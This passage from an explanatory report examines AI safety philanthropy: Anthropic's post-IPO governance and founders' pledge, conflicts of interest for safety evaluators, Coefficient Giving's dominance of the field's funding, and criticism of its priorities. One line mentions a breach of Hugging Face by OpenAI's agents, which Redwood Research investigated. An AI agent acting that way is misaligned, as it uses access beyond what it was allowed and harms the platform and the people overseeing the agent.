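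- The trust holds the only Class T share, which elects and removes a majority of the directors. It gives the trust no vote on general shareholder matters.
- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Neither share pays its holder anything. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that because the board has seven seats, the trust fills four and the general shareholder vote fills three. If every public shareholder opposed a candidate the founders supported for one of those three seats, the founders would still win, by 50.1% to 49.9%. They could not use the same votes to replace the trust's four directors. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that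 holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The trust has the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but its majority is weaker than that because one of the four has an additional approval requirement, Zinner notes, and because seats can fall vacant. Trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, but another of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty on October 7. For about five months, then, the trust had only three appointees among six directors, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

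Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The earlier charter that loops examined had no such override, and loops guessed that the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The founders, several of whom have EA ties, are therefore a more important source of EA influence over the company than today's trustees.

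### The 80% pledge

All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in Anthropic. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, so the pledge covers about 1.34 billion shares, which were worth about $112 billion at the offering price of $83. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, gives the same figure. The pledge is about 14 times the $8 billion-plus that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. Spending it would take 56 years at the rate Coefficient expects for 2026, $2 billion a year.

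The pledge's value depends almost entirely on Anthropic's share price. Transformer valued the same pledge at $37.8 billion earlier in the year, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Its value has since roughly tripled, although no one pledged more, and it could fall just as quickly. The pledge is also not legally binding, and critics of EA worry that newly rich people's values will change. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar, a severe critic of the movement, told Transformer that he mostly trusted Anthropic's employees to honor their pledges.

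None of the $112 billion is earmarked for AI safety. The founders could give it to global health, animal welfare, scientific research or almost anything else, and the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one of them will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a children's savings program. Even money given through EA-linked advisors may go to other causes. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient is a favorite of Anthropic's executives and likely to be a main vehicle for the new wealth, but about half of what it plans to give in 2026 is for global health charities that GiveWell recommends.

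Anthropic has separately put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock and worth some $70 billion at the offering price, into its own charitable fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The company has ruled out spending the fund on lobbying or political donations but has said little about who will receive the money, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026).

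Employees may give a comparable amount. The founders' pledge, the company's fund and a program that supports employee donations should together put about 20% of Anthropic's equity toward public benefit, according to the Korean news report *AI발 고용 충격 대비"⋯앤트로픽, 지분 5% 공익기금 출연* (정, 2026). The fund accounts for 5%, and the founders' pledge comes to about 8%. By a rough calculation, that leaves around 7% for the employee program, or roughly $100 billion at the offering valuation, including shares that the company adds to match employees' gifts.

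Little of this money is available to donate yet. A tender offer in February 2026 let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, but many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. Donors are already taking the expected money into account. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, argued in December 2025 that if much more money was about to reach the charities he cared about, his own donations would do more good before it arrived.

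### Paying the people who assess your employer

Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy recommends that major AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Owning shares would clearly break that rule, but it is less clear whether receiving donations from shareholders would. Karnofsky raised this problem, writing that many employees had social ties to the AI safety community and could be "a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

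Groups in the field have very different policies on accepting money from AI companies and their employees, according to a comparison by Transformer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from AI company employees.

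METR's rule is the strictest of these, but it would still seem to allow a large gift of Anthropic stock from an ordinary Anthropic engineer, who is not an executive and may never deal with METR. METR says it has generally been much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. That is reassuring, but outsiders could check the stricter practice more easily if METR published it. The publisher of Transformer has such a rule, and does not currently take personal donations from employees of companies developing frontier AI.

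The lack of a policy probably matters less for MIRI, because Transformer expects little Anthropic money to reach it or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. If donors prefer groups whose work Anthropic finds useful, those groups will hire and publish more while the harshest critics stay small, even if no donor asks a grantee to go easy on the company. Donation rules cannot solve this problem. Karnofsky has argued for getting companies to take more steps that reduce risk without slowing them down, which critics see as motivated reasoning. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

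Her accusation is hard to assess, since a funder may reject PauseAI's strategy for other reasons, and Moskovitz wants AI companies to slow down. The broader prediction assumes that thousands of employees will make similar choices. Some of them disagree with the company's policies and may well fund its critics, as employees of drug companies sometimes do. There will be little evidence either way until they can sell their shares. But the conflict of interest already exists, because even hoping for a donation from Anthropic's staff gives an organization a reason to soften a report.

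TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* identifies a different risk, that the budget for scrutinizing AI companies could come to depend on their share prices. A crash would then shrink that budget just when the companies were under the most pressure to cut corners. For now, this risk lies mostly in the future. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and its money still comes overwhelmingly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

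Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and sources of financial support, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides what to do, from telling the other approvers to removing the person from the investigation. This is more than Open Philanthropy described when it disclosed its ties to OpenAI in 2017. Staff also may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, but the public summary of the policy does not name those companies, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether Anthropic is one of them.

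## How far one funder shapes what the field studies

Coefficient Giving still supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, though Anthropic's shareholders may one day pay for much of the field. Manifund, a platform for small grants, keeps a table of the main funders. The last row below adds up Manifund's figures from November 2026.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
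| Coefficient Giving | Advisor to Good Ventures and other donors | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advisor to major donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Dustin Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
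| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several donors | $0 | $45M |
| Six smaller funders | | $32M | $93M |
| Total | | $566M | $1,852M |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Its share is falling because other funders' giving is growing even faster than its own.

Both percentages are rough. The $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and excluding all of that would lower the 2025 share to 67%. SFF's total also includes other causes, and only 86% of its 2025 money went to AI (JuanGarcia, 2025, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*). The same money can be counted twice when one funder gives to another. Coefficient does not publish all its grants, so its true share could be higher.

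The 2026 figures are mostly plans. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November 1, and without its $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%. Coefficient's $1 billion is also uncertain. By the same date, its public database showed $287 million for 2026, and three large grants that Manifund found were missing from the database add at least $240 million. The table also leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety research, so Coefficient's share of all AI safety spending is smaller than its share of the philanthropy.

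### Separate funds with the same donors

Tallinn was SFF's only funder until Moskovitz joined him in 2026. Of the $63.13 million the fund recommended in its main round that year, Tallinn is giving $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Tallinn's share is almost exactly the amount SFF recommended in 2025, so Moskovitz's money accounts for nearly all of the growth. Both men also back Lightcone Commons.

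Counting these gifts would raise the share that comes from Moskovitz and Tuna by only about two percentage points. It matters more that other people choose the grants. At SFF, several part-time evaluators compete to persuade the donors. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one evaluator, calls the process slow and bad for applicants, but estimates that SFF's decisions achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. The organizers expected to give $2–4 million through one of the three tracks, the Freedom Track, but recommended $31.22 million.

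The group of people making these judgments is still fairly small. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz as evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and both now also evaluate for Lightcone Commons. SFF also asked nine outside organizations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. At least two of the four it names, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and FAR AI, have received Good Ventures money.

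The donors' wealth may also rise and fall together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI.

### Which groups exist

A large funder steers a field most directly by deciding which organizations get started and which survive. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) cites MATS as a success. When Open Philanthropy first funded the program, with $250,000 in 2019, MATS was a side project by a few students. Its first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100.

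Refusals to fund work are harder to trace, but one set became public in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas that together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision. It said that it had expanded too fast for its leaders to engage properly with each area, and that the choice did not reflect the value of the work.

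In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Benjamin Todd (2025) tried to work out what Good Ventures had stopped funding. Todd listed many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, high school outreach, and the rationality community, a movement that overlaps with EA and includes MIRI and the discussion site LessWrong. Many think tanks outside the US also lacked full support because they did not want to seem influenced by an American organization.

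Todd guessed that groups in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. As an SFF evaluator, he estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to win a grant in its latest round. A small cut for Good Ventures could therefore be very large for the people it affected. When Open Philanthropy shared *An update from Good Ventures* on the EA Forum, it called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk".

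Good Ventures later relaxed these refusals. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported that Good Ventures would again consider funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case. The next day, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that some conservative groups might still be a poor fit for Good Ventures and invited other donors to fund them.

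People dispute whether the refusals held back conservative work on AI policy. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team (posting as lukeprog, 2024) tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about its grants. In the discussion that followed, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy. But he said other donors had millions of dollars available for it, perhaps tens of millions, and that his team had found few good proposals despite years of looking.

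A commenter replied that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from founding such groups. If so, the funder partly caused the shortage of proposals. Neither side could easily prove its case, because funders receive no applications from groups that were never founded.

The same commenter said Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, which Muehlhauser denied. The commenter was counting only grants that would not have happened without Open Philanthropy's advice, which is hard to measure. As a share of all the money directed, 95% would be too high now, because other donors supplied over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025, or about a fifth.

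### Which topics get a call for proposals

The 2016 MIRI review was an early case of this funder judging a research agenda. The funder has since influenced far more research through calls for proposals, in which it tells researchers in advance what it wants to pay for.

In the fall of 2024, a LessWrong user classified the technical safety grants in Open Philanthropy's public database, mostly by their titles. The grants made so far that year totaled $28 million, and 68% of the money had gone to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. Excluding those, technical safety funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The user worried that the field would learn exactly when dangerous systems had arrived without being any better able to prevent or control them.

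An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that many of the evaluation grants had come from one call for proposals. He defended the choice by arguing that clear evidence of what models can do might persuade people to put safeguards in place. He also pointed out that the database was incomplete. Coefficient later gave the total for 2024 as $46 million. If both figures cover the same kind of work, evaluations received between 41% and 80% of the money, depending on where the other $18 million went, and even 41% is a lot for one topic.

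In 2025, Open Philanthropy published a detailed call for proposals covering several research directions and simplified its approval process. Its technical safety giving rose to $157 million that same year, across more than 200 grants. According to the letter, the call helped bring about the increase.

Coefficient had given little before this, and admits that it was slow to act on its own view that better AI models were making technical safety work more productive. It was glad that another fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had paid for some of this work in the meantime. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker for technical safety, blamed a shortage of staff to investigate grants, and had also been surprised by how few excellent proposals were ready to fund. That sounds more like understaffing than a considered judgment against the neglected topics, though the effect on a researcher who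 needed a grant in 2023 was much the same.

Open Philanthropy did make a judgment about theoretical work. Todd lists most work on agent foundations, MIRI's old specialty, among the things it considered below its bar for funding. Some theorists complain that talented people now do experimental work they don't believe in because that's where the jobs are. Theorists can apply to other funders, but usually for much less money. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, gave a total of $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

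Coefficient's influence over what the field studies will probably grow. Its AI teams now put more effort into finding gaps in the field, designing organizations to fill them and recruiting founders, and they closed a call for proposals to free up staff. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which seeks founders for a list of such organizations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. This approach is a good way to get neglected work done if Coefficient is right about what is missing. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has warned colleagues against treating grantees almost like subcontractors, which he calls the "strategic funder" trap.

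Other funders can set topics too. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million, in collaboration with Macroscopic, for work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. Other donors can also affect where Good Ventures' money goes, because many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from one source. A dollar from someone else may let them accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

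### What applicants expect

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong's parent organization, says that Open Philanthropy's staff discouraged him from working on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a later project meant to bring in more donors. He largely blames Open Philanthropy for how centralized the funding became. One commenter disagreed, arguing that Tallinn was the natural funder for these projects and that Open Philanthropy's money would not have made the field more independent. Habryka answered that he had only wanted help with development and running costs.

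In response to the complaint, Moskovitz said he regretted the lost time. He accepted that, if Habryka had read people's feelings correctly, there was "empirically a chilling effect" from his own decisions, though he had not intended one.

Muehlhauser's critic thought, as a best guess, that people who attacked Moskovitz or Good Ventures might well lose grants. Muehlhauser responded with examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticizing AI companies, though a few turned out to involve people it had not funded. Because the examples are about criticism of AI companies such as OpenAI, they don't show whether people are free to criticize their own funder.

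Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, is better evidence. Its evaluators include Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, yet Moskovitz is one of its donors, with about $5 million planned for the first round. He is evidently willing to give money to a prominent critic and let others decide how to spend it. A newcomer with no reputation may still prefer to keep quiet.

### Critics of the premises

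In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped EA with transhumanism, longtermism and several other movements, and traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that talk of safety helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm their products already do to marginalized people. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that researchers should build AI for defined tasks instead.

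Many researchers outside EA are worried too, which counts against the claim about ideology. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group with Open Philanthropy funding, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of them presumably had no connection to EA.

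But this does not answer the complaint about priorities, because a person can fear extinction and still think that present harms get too little money. SFF's Fairness Track, whose name comes closest to Gebru and Torres's concerns, received $8.02 million in 2026, about 13% of the round. Gebru and Torres's argument about testing also deserves more attention from funders than their history of ideas does, since so much of the 2024 money went to testing.

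Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors (2024) studied the field's culture by looking at web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Shared training in programs such as BlueDot's fits this conclusion.

Defenders can point to sharp disagreements among people the same donors support, though most of these concern how likely a catastrophe is and what would prevent it. Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, and he suspects that people in EA soften their warnings to seem respectable. Muehlhauser denies this. He thinks the disagreement is mostly about how confident anyone can be about technologies nobody understands yet, and he says Open Philanthropy's own AI staff often disagree about which grants are good enough. Almost everyone involved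 already agrees that catastrophe is the right thing to worry about, which is close to what Ahmed and her co-authors found.

### Activists and politicians

Holly Elmore of PauseAI says Coefficient refused to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic. Her complaint is nearly the opposite of Gebru and Torres's, since she accepts that the danger is real. Groups that want to restrict AI have a possible donor in Tallinn, whose priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches. But all of SFF's 2026 giving is about a sixteenth of what Coefficient expects to spend, so a rejection by Coefficient hurts a group whatever the reason.

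Coefficient does fund scrutiny of AI companies. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, it funds Redwood Research, which investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October 2026 Coefficient also announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that nobody can say their policy grants protect an investment. This makes Elmore's explanation less likely, although it does not settle what happens to the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to an unnamed nonprofit.

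Critics in Washington say EA donors frighten people into accepting regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that suited it, and the Department of War's slogan against effective altruism followed in 2026. EA-linked donors and their opponents both spend heavily on policy. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. They add that the committee received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while committees favoring AI safety had become a major source of money. Their article appeared in Transformer, which is itself funded mainly by Coefficient.

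Political attacks may also affect what gets studied. When Moskovitz explained the 2024 cuts, he gave anxiety about retribution for his political work as an example of a non-financial burden, and said he had enough conviction to bear it. A donor less sure of a cause might drop it, and the field would then lose that line of work without anyone having judged the research.

### Money from companies and governments

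The newest large funders make the field less dependent on Moskovitz, but several have their own interests. The OpenAI Foundation's work on AI covers biological and cyber risks, model safety and the effects on young people. AI safety researchers have no way to apply to it for funding, and much of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all contributed to an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, alongside Tallinn and several foundations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That fund appears to be winding down.

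Government funding is usually more independent, but the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, some of it from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the US, the research agencies DARPA and NSF offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies, their employees or governments. It has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August.
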